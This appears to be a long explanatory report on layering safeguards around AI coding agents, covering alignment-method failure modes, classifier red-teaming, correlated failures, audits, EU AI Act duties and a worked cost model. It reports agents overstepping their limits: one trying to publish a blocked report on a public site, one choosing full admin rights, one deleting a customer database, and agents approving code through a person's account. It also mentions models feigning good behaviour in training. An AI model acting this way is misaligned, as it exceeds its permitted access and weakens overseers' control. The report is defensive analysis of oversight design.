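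Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment methods, which are ways of training or designing a model to do what people intend. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model pretending to behave well during training, or tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Five of the conditions could each defeat three relatively cheap methods: training a model on ratings from people, training it on ratings from another AI model, and training it under the supervision of a weaker model. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applied its training to new situations in a dangerous way.

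Some combinations looked more promising. One method has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another adjusts the internal signals that drive a model's behaviour. Dung and Mai found that each could cover most of the other's weaknesses, though both could still fail in new situations. Nobody has yet shown that the two methods work together in a leading model.

This analysis rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call it exploratory. It lists ways a method might fail but doesn't estimate how often it would, so it can't supply a number for the calculations above. It does suggest that an operator should count several similar kinds of training as closer to one layer than to three. Limits on what the agent can reach don't share most of those weaknesses, because they work however the model turned out.

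### Opponents that look for the gap

Unlike accidents, attackers look for gaps in the safeguards and can keep trying. If the safeguards together let 1 per cent of attacks through at random, an attacker who makes 100 different attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. Against such an attacker, the average miss rate matters less than whether a gap exists and how long it takes to find.

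A safeguard's miss rate also depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. One classifier let through 3 per cent of the requests from one automated attacker and 19 per cent from another, even though the second had a thirtieth of the search budget. Most of the other safeguards made no measurable difference against the first attacker, so an operator who judged the protection by the number of layers would have badly overestimated it.

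Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than they would have estimated from testing each safeguard alone. They used small, older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The result is still a good reason to test the safeguards together, since each one can change what reaches the next.

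Copies of the same protection are especially weak here, because somebody with the key to one of ten identical locks can open them all. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, note the common argument that duplication without variety is useless against a systematic attack. Some people also doubt the value of variety, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the probability methods engineers use for accidental failures can also help them decide how to combine defences.

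Defenders can adapt as well. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research attack its classifier, then strengthened the classifier and let Apollo test it again. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, though it also missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. A real attacker, however, would then look for weaknesses in the new version. Anthropic warns against using the 7 per cent as an estimate for ordinary traffic, where most harmful actions are not deliberate attacks.

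An AI agent can search for gaps in safeguards without any hostile intent, because when one way of finishing its task fails, it tries another. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user. A more capable agent can come up with more alternatives, and the safeguards might miss any one of them. Yang's figures don't account for this, because the test actions were fixed in advance and neither an attacker nor an agent could revise them after a refusal.

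One defence is to limit the number of attempts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This ends a long search for an action the classifier will allow, but it relies on user approval, which did far worse in Anthropic's experiment. Users may take the prompt more seriously if they are told that several of the agent's actions were just blocked, but the experiment didn't test this.

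### When another layer helps and when it backfires

Overlap between two layers reduces the value of the second, but rarely to nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact sum for two layers that check the same input:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and, when the miss rates are equal, 1 if the layers always fail together. For two layers that each miss 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were unrelated. The second layer still stops nearly half of what the first one misses.

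Experiments on separately written programs support the same conclusion. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of their 48 programs vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not correct mistakes shared by at least two programs in a trio, and the worst trios still failed 419 times per million cases. *Modelling software design diversity*, an earlier review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

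Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another of the same kind. In Yang's tests, three judges plus the fixed rules caught more harmful actions than four judges. Summed over the four possible trios of judges, the rules caught 86 actions that the trio had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat requests for human review as misses. If those requests count as catches, the numbers are 31 and 21.

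Each new layer also adds false alarms. Five layers that each wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless actions will together block almost 10 per cent if their mistakes are independent (1 − 0.98⁵). Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, which together refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with a prediction of 60 per cent. Requests in such tests often resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but few people would keep using a tool that refused anywhere near 83 per cent of their harmless requests.

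Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe, because users who are tired of false alarms may turn the safeguards off. Suppose a single layer misses 10 per cent of problems when it is on, and people bypass it 5 per cent of the time. Overall, it lets through 14.5 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10). Now suppose the operator adds an equally good, independent layer controlled by the same setting, so that one bypass turns off both. If the extra interruptions raise the bypass rate to 20 per cent, the pair lets through 20.8 per cent (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01).

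People may also take less care because they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. Adding guards also adds people who might steal. The second nurses who confirmed high-risk medicines without checking them may likewise have been relying on the first nurse to catch any mistakes.

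Adding a safeguard can make people less careful, and whether this cancels the benefit depends on how much less careful they become. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of harmful actions. The operator adds a classifier that misses 10 per cent, and the reviewer relaxes so much that she misses 60 per cent. If their failures are otherwise independent, together they miss 6 per cent, still a large improvement. But if someone switches the classifier off a quarter of the time without her knowing, its actual miss rate is 32.5 per cent. Together they then miss 19.5 per cent, almost as much as the reviewer missed alone.

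In general, the new layer makes things worse if its real miss rate is higher than the reviewer's old miss rate divided by her new one. In this example, that threshold is a third (20 ÷ 60). A weak classifier that people trust too much could easily exceed it. None of these experiments measured how much reviewers relax when they know a classifier is also checking, so an operator can't yet look up the figure. It would help to show reviewers when the classifier is off, so they know they are the only check.

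## What do rules, audits and penalties add?

Operators can usually switch a safeguard off, and it prevents no harm while it is off. The standard remedy is compliance-based governance, in which a regulator or an employer requires the safeguard and enforces the rule. Such enforcement has prevented many injuries at work and on the roads, but the reasons it worked there apply much better to some rules about AI agents than to others.

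### Where enforcement works

California's workplace-safety agency picks some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a US House committee. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

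Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, when its safety record would probably improve anyway, as a road's often does after a few unlucky years. Random selection keeps that improvement from being mistaken for an effect of the inspection. The comparison may still understate the effect of inspections, because the 409 employers not selected also knew that an inspector might come.

When enforcement works, fear of penalties isn't necessarily the reason. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard can fine the owner, but she can also make him fit one, and the guard then protects workers who have never read the rule. Some of the benefit of enforcement may therefore come from making workplaces where mistakes do less harm.

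Speed cameras are closer to pure deterrence, because they don't change the road itself. Wilson, Willis and colleagues (2010) reviewed the research in *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* and found that speeds and crashes fell in every study that measured them. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8 to 49 per cent. The reviewers would not give an overall figure because the studies differed so much and many had weak designs. None of the studies came from a low-income country, although most road crashes happen in such countries, according to the University of Queensland (2010).

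Random breath tests show how much deterrence can achieve. A review of 23 studies of police checkpoints for The Community Guide, which assesses public-health measures in the United States, found that random testing typically cut crashes thought to involve alcohol by 18 per cent. GRSP's *Drink Drive FactSheet* (2025) lists other reviews that found reductions of 17 to 22 per cent, one of which identifies high visibility and public awareness as key to success. Police can test only a small share of drivers on any night, so most of the benefit presumably comes from people who never meet a patrol but decide not to risk driving after drinking. About four in five of these crashes still happen, so barriers and airbags are still needed to limit the harm.

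Speeding and drink-driving are unusually well suited to enforcement. Police can detect a breach in seconds, drivers believe they might be caught, and the speed or alcohol level that police measure is closely tied to the harm. Rules about AI agents often lack at least one of these features.

| Rule | Can an inspector detect a breach? | Does keeping the rule prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive no faster than 50 km/h | Yes, with a camera | Yes, because crash energy grows with the square of speed |
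| Keep backups where the agent can't reach them | Yes, by checking permissions and restoring a test copy | Yes, for deletions |
| Leave approval prompts switched on | Yes, from settings and logs | Only a little, if users approve nearly everything |
| Read each approval prompt before answering | Hardly, because the log records only the click | Probably, if the user understands the command |
| Send staff on a yearly security course | Yes, from attendance records | Hardly, to judge by the phishing trial in San Diego |

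An employer can check that approval prompts are turned on, but not whether people think carefully before approving. Backups can be checked directly. This is a good reason to write more rules about permissions, backups and network access, and fewer about how attentive people should be.

Audits are more likely to detect a breach the more often people repeat it. Suppose a company reviews a random 2 per cent of its agent sessions. It has a 2 per cent chance of noticing an employee who turns off a required safeguard once, but an 87 per cent chance of noticing one who does so in 100 sessions a year (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Audits are therefore well suited to routine violations but much less useful against a single slip, and a later review can't restore a database that an agent has already deleted.

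### Compliance on paper

Inspectors who check documents may learn little about the conditions they describe. European law will require many operators to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when companies have to show they have done so, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart identifies the overseer but does not show whether she has time for the job or has ever stopped the system. Ontario's hospitals may have had a similar gap between reported and actual use of their surgical checklists.

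Public promises are even harder to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

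The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 scoring zero. The study checked three items for each of the 16 companies, so about eight of the 48 checks were passes, all at five companies. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many promises the companies broke, but it does show that, well over a year after most of them signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had kept their promises.

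Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. For example, it would be much clearer whether a company had hired an outside auditor by a certain date than whether it had empowered its safety staff, an item in the 2023 commitments.

Outside auditors can check what a company keeps from the public, but their reports are less reliable if the company hires them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. An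 auditor who wants another contract from an AI company has the same reason to be lenient, although AI companies get more public attention than a factory in Gujarat.

### Duties that people cannot fulfil

Some rules fail even when everybody tries to follow them. Governments use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit or who waits for trial in jail, and many laws require an official to oversee the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that the official is free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

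All of these policies assume that the official can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green's survey suggests that people generally can't. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often replace a correct recommendation with a worse one. He argues that the policies also do harm, by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and by letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. Dobbe raises the same concern about frontline staff, who may take the blame for failures they have little control over.

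Green's evidence is a reason not to assume that human oversight will work, though people do sometimes catch problems that machines miss. The volunteer in the AI Security Institute's incident refused malicious code without any special tools. But he was judging one unusual request, while a benefits officer may see dozens of similar cases a day.

Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review and approval. This moves the burden from the official using the algorithm to the agency that adopted it. The requirement could also become paperwork if reviewers accept a description of the oversight instead of test results. Lawmakers have not generally followed Green's advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026)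 describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on both the companies that develop AI systems, called providers, and the operators who use them, called deployers. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or as safety components in medical devices. Before the Act passed, the European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market were high-risk. A coding agent with access to a car-rental database would probably not be classed as high-risk, even if it could do a lot of damage.

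Even for high-risk systems, most of the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and governments were late in setting up the national authorities. Those authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), enforcement can begin in practice only in countries that have set up an authority.

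The delay was defensible, since companies without standards to follow might have produced little except paperwork. But the Commission first proposed the clause about over-reliance on AI in April 2021, when few offices had a chatbot, let alone an agent that could delete their files. Because of the delay, the clause will take effect more than six and a half years after it was proposed.

The 2026 regulation also exempts models of a high-risk system that are already on the market when the duties start, but all the duties apply once their design changes significantly. Some providers may therefore put off a redesign that would make their systems safer.

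#### Article 9: foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to evaluate the risks of a high-risk system both in its intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Safety engineers use much the same order, because a design change keeps working after people forget their training.

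The Act is less clear about how far providers must protect people from misuse. The clause requiring protective measures mentions only the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph on choosing those measures also covers misuse. Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, instructions should cover foreseeable misuse, and dealing with that misuse should not require extra training of the system. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is therefore enough. A regulator could answer that providers must first use design to address every risk they have evaluated. The regulator's reading seems better, but no court has settled the matter.

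Published bypass rates would help the regulator. Anthropic has reported an experiment in which most testers approved dangerous actions without reading them, so a provider can no longer easily claim that nobody expected reviewers to do this.

#### Article 14: human oversight

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to override the system's output and use a button or similar means to stop it "in a safe state". The safe state matters for agents because interrupting them halfway through a job can cause further damage. A design that forced users to run to the computer to stop an agent, as Summer Yue had to, would be hard to defend under this rule.

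The Act lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer, or do both. A measure can therefore be a firm limit on what the system can do or an instruction that somebody should keep watch.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt this provision will do much good in its present form. The provider must make awareness possible, but automation bias also depends on workload, motivation and how the office is organised, which the deployer controls. People may also know about a bias and still fail to resist it, and Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself.

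Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody knows this. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests another way around the problem. A regulator could require deployers to mix harmless test cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work and record how many she catches. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The deployer could use the results to reduce the reviewer's workload or change the design, instead of reminding her to pay attention.

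For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The value of this rule depends largely on how independent the two checks are. Two officers who see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score may well make the same mistake, and the second may sign because the first did. National law can also waive the requirement for police, border control and asylum work, where a false match can have especially serious consequences.

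#### Article 26: the deployer's duties

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term.

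Article 26 sets no limit on how many decisions an overseer may review in a day, though a regulator might treat enough time as part of the "necessary support". It also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Anthropic's testers did worse the more prompts they had already answered. An operator could give overseers whose performance declines in the same way a certificate, a manager's backing and the authority to stop the system, and still have very little oversight.

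| Duty | Who must act | When it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks by design (Article 9) | Provider | The provider overlooks a kind of failure |
| Inform and train deployers (Article 9) | Provider | Nobody reads or remembers the information |
| Make awareness of automation bias possible (Article 14) | Provider | The overseer knows about the bias and still approves |
| Provide a safe way to stop (Article 14) | Provider | Nobody notices in time to use it |
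| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | The overseer has too many cases |
| Keep logs for six months (Article 26) | Deployer | Nobody looks at them |

The duty to report incidents could backfire if every report led to a fine, since staff who fear punishment tend to keep quiet. American aviation regulators avoid this by waiving the penalty for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Europe's new authorities could do something similar by saving their heaviest fines for companies that conceal incidents.

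#### A ban that expects circumvention

The 2026 regulation weakened the Act's existing requirement that all providers and deployers ensure their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support staff's knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The loss may be small, since training achieved little against phishing.

The same regulation added the Act's clearest example of a rule written on the assumption that users will misbehave. The rule bans the sale of AI systems designed to produce sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans a system not designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct any misuse that comes to light, including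 misuse by users who bypassed the safeguards.

A provider therefore can't defend itself just by saying that its terms of service forbade such images. Like the designers in Vision Zero's third rule, it has to take further steps when users disobey. The ban covers only one, exceptionally clear kind of harm, but legislators could apply the same structure to others, such as unauthorised payments by agents.

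### Who pays for forgiving design

Without outside pressure, companies often have too little reason to build products that let users recover from mistakes. The maker pays to develop an undo function and store the data it needs, but when an agent deletes a database, much of the harm falls on other people, such as the PocketOS customers who arrived to collect a car. Bad publicity can give companies a reason to act, as when Railway extended its 48-hour delay after the accident. But publicity comes after the harm, and a less prominent failure might not have produced any.

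Sweden's experience shows how hard it is to turn such a responsibility into law. The 1997 decision gave road designers ultimate responsibility only as a principle. *How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* (Belin and Tillgren, 2012) describes how, in 1998, the head of a road-safety charity accused the Swedish Road Administration of causing the deaths of two men in a crash. The press took up the story, and the government promised an inquiry into the legal responsibility of road authorities. In the same programme, it announced a review of the charity's use of public money.

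The inquiry reported in 2000 that the designers' duty to prevent injuries was in principle unregulated, unlike in aviation, on the railways or at work. It proposed a law covering all designers. Three more inquiries, the last in 2008, also proposed binding duties, though by then the proposals covered only road authorities. By the end of 2009 only two rules were in force or on the way. One required government agencies to buy safe cars, fitted with alcohol interlocks where possible. The other made the state responsible for preventing serious injuries on the trans-European road network, which carried 62 per cent of traffic on national roads but was only about 20 per cent of their length. Sweden adopted that rule because of an EU directive it had opposed.

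The government said that a wider law might be too expensive and would add to the regulatory burden. Belin and Tillgren explain the outcome with a theory from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The benefits of safer roads are spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know that a barrier saved them, while the costs fall on a few road authorities that know exactly what they stand to lose and have good access to ministers. A law to make AI companies pay for safer agents would face the same imbalance.

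From 2003 Sweden also had a road traffic inspectorate, but it was a unit inside the Road Administration with no legal powers of its own. It publicly criticised the Administration for lacking a safety culture, and it disappeared in a reorganisation in 2009. A safety team inside an AI company would be in a similar position, since the company it criticises can reorganise it.

Sweden's roads became much safer even without the law. The state spent more on safety measures, worked with other bodies to publish crash-test results that would influence carmakers, and brought designers together to solve particular problems. Belin and Tillgren therefore hesitate to call the lack of a law a failure, and suggest that a law may not have been the best tool. But the Swedish state owned the main roads and could pay for cable barriers itself, whereas private companies own the leading AI agents. A government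 that wants backups or spending limits built into those agents has to persuade the companies, buy only products that have these features, or pass a law.

Tingvall now thinks roads may need legislation too, and suggests a "duty of care" law to protect citizens from poor design and operation. Looking back on Vision Zero, he argues that rules for road users have served as an excuse for not changing the system, much as Green argues that human oversight provides an excuse for bad algorithms.

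For AI agents, such a duty would require makers or operators to take reasonable precautions against the errors and violations they can foresee. It would go out of date more slowly than a list of required features, because a court could ask whether a 48-hour undo window was reasonable for the agents of that year without waiting for a new regulation. But it is vague, and companies might not learn what counts as reasonable until somebody has been hurt and a case has gone through the courts.

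The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for some harm caused by defects, even if nobody can prove negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers their lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts.

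Liability could also encourage the wrong safeguards. The easiest way for an agent's maker to protect itself is to ask the user to approve every action, so that after an accident it can use the log to show that the user agreed. A useful duty of care would have to rule out that defence where the maker knew, or should have known, that most users approve without reading.

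## How would a layered design for one AI agent be built?

An operator has to decide which safeguards to build and in what order. In an invented example, a company's eight developers make booking software for dentists. Their coding agent can change the live database of 50,000 customers because it sometimes has to correct faulty records. The engineering manager chooses the agent's permissions, so she is the operator. So far she has given it a digital key to everything in the company's hosting account, told it not to delete customer data, and left the approval prompts on.

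### What could go wrong, and who could cause it

With that key, the agent could delete records, overwrite them with wrong values, send customers' details to an outsider or email customers by mistake. Staff can restore deleted or overwritten records from a good copy, but they can't undo a leak or recall a sent email.

A vague request can lead an agent to do something the user didn't intend. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. For example, "Remove the test customers" would be underspecified at a company with a real customer called Test Valley Dental.

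The manager next estimates how often people or agents will defeat each safeguard. One of her safeguards requires a second developer to approve every change to the code, and it may be weaker than it looks. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji and two engineers direct many coding agents. Over two weeks in October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting routine updates by a bot. According to the records, someone other than the author approved every change. But for 71 (27 per cent), the only valid approval came from an agent acting through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, and no record shows which.

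| Safeguard | How it could fail | Bypass rate to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to delete | Agent ignores it or loses track of it | 12% |
| Approval prompts | Developer starts a session with them off | 25% |
| Second developer's approval of code | Agent approves through a person's account | Up to 27% |
| Narrow permissions | Manager grants full access to save time | Unknown, so check every key |
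| Backups | Manager lets them lapse or leaves them within the agent's reach | Unknown, so test a restore |

These figures are starting guesses. The 12 per cent comes from 25 simulated runs of one model that was already part-way through an attack, and the 27 per cent comes from one very small company. The manager should replace them with her own data as soon as she has some.

### Five layers, in order

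She starts by removing permissions the agent doesn't need, because this protects the database even when nobody is paying attention. Most coding doesn't require real customer data, so the agent gets a test copy of the database filled with invented customers. It corrects live records through a separate account that can edit a few named fields, in at most 20 records an hour, and can't delete or export anything.

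The agent shouldn't choose these permissions itself. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. The auto-mode classifier blocked it. People make the same mistake. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the key in the PocketOS accident gave access to the customer's whole Railway account. Railway offered narrower keys, but its set-up process didn't make clear which to pick, and the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. A manager who finds such a key should replace it and make the narrow key the easiest one to create.

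Next she makes the remaining changes reversible. Abdelwahab describes the aim as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The database keeps the old version of every record for 30 days, larger changes wait in a holding area, and a copy goes each night to an account that neither the agent nor the developers can alter. The deletion at PocketOS had also made the customer's backups look unavailable, so Railway now delays deleting backups too.

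A leak can't be undone, so the manager then blocks a few actions outright. The agent may never send customer data outside the company, delete a backup, turn off a log or change its own permissions. Ordinary software enforces this list, whatever the model infers about the user's wishes. Claude Code has a similar category of "hard denies", which its classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings and let the classifier judge the rest. Anthropic published that article to promote its own product, so it is better evidence of how customers set up the agent than of how safe the result is. The manager should keep the list short, because each entry will sometimes block legitimate work and give somebody a reason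 to ask for an exception.

An automatic classifier checks every action the agent is still able to take. Its main weakness is in judging whether the user has agreed to an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a tidy-up has not necessarily agreed to a deletion. Permissions and backups don't depend on that judgement, which is a good reason to build them first.

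The last layer is human review, for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as emailing every customer or changing the structure of the live database. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its customers seem to agree. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who checks every step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who stopped the classifier from approving messages to other people.

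### What each design would cost

To compare designs, suppose the agent makes ten harmful attempts a month and each success causes a loss equal to 100 hours of staff time. Both numbers are invented. The miss rates (86.4 per cent for approval prompts and 11 per cent for the classifier) come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and the 25 per cent bypass rate comes from its figures on real sessions. Applying the bypass rate to the classifier as well is an assumption. The expected monthly loss is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the loss per success.

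| Design | Calculation | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Approval prompts | 10 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864) × 100 | 898 |
| Classifier | 10 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11) × 100 | 333 |
| Each loss limited to 5 units, no check | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Classifier, and each loss limited to 5 units | 10 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11) × 5 | 17 |

Limiting the loss helps more than either check, even if nobody checks anything. This result depends largely on the choice of 5 units, so the manager has to make sure the loss really is that small. If restoring 20 records takes a developer two hours and apologising to the customers takes another three, 5 units is about right. If nobody has ever tried to restore a record, the figure is untested and may be too low.

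Other inputs matter too:

| What changes | Classifier alone | Classifier with loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 333 | 17 |
| Nobody skips the classifier | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier misses 17% instead of 11% | 378 | 19 |
| One attempt in ten is a leak, which the limit can't reduce | 333 | 48 |
| Skipping the classifier also removes the loss limit | 333 | 254 |

The 17 per cent comes from Anthropic's test of its classifier on 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at the company. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent, but even at 30 per cent the classifier would perform much better than the prompts.

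A shared off switch again increases the loss the most, from 17 units to 254. The manager should therefore put the loss limit where developers can't change it, even if she lets them skip the classifier.

Approval prompts would do better than a classifier that people skip a quarter of the time if the reviewer never skipped a prompt and missed fewer than a third of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers were far less reliable, missing about 83 per cent of harmful actions even early in their sessions.

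The calculation must also include legitimate work that the classifier blocks. Suppose 10,000 of the agent's actions need checking each month and the classifier is on for 7,500 of them. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, the company would have 30 wrongful blocks a month. The agent usually finds another way, so if each block wastes six minutes, the total is 3 units.

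A stricter classifier would catch more dangerous actions but also block more harmless ones. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 17 per cent for both stages together, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 640 actions a month.

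| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harm plus blocked work, no loss limit | 300 + 64 = about 363 | 378 + 3 = about 381 |
| Harm plus blocked work, with loss limit | 15 + 64 = about 79 | 19 + 3 = about 22 |

Without a loss limit, the stricter filter is slightly better. When a limit reduces the loss from a mistake from 100 units to 5, the stricter filter isn't worth the interruptions. Even without the limit, its advantage would disappear if the extra blocks raised the bypass rate from 25 to just over 27 per cent.

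The loss limit also takes time, since somebody has to maintain it and large jobs have to wait. If that took 40 hours a month, the limit would save at least as much time as it took if the agent made at least 1.3 harmful attempts a month. For a company whose agent makes one attempt a year, the limit would take more time than it saved in an average month. The company might still want it if losing its database once would force it to close.

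### Where to spend people's attention

Some researchers doubt that people can keep overseeing agents well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its supervisor gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. Agents make supervision harder by producing plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

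Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI models often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals could strengthen both traits in the agent's output, and users would then read even less.

This is a position paper, and its case rests mostly on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, including a study of people writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues answer the possible objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Nobody has followed overseers of agents for long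 enough to measure a loss of skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it looks more like tiredness than lost skill. The distinction matters to the manager because overseers can recover from tiredness by taking a break, but they need practice to keep their skills.

To limit tiredness, the paper proposes breaks, rotating between tasks, automating checks that need no judgement, and reviewing related changes together. To preserve skill, it recommends that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the invented company, the developers could take turns as reviewer for a week at a time, and each could correct a few records by hand every month. The reviewer should not be the developer whose deadline depends on the decision, since Mitchell and colleagues advise against overseers who benefit from approval.

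They also propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Before opening a request to correct faulty phone numbers, a reviewer could write down how many records she expects it to change. If she writes 12 and the request is for 4,000, she has a reason to stop, however persuasive the agent's explanation is.

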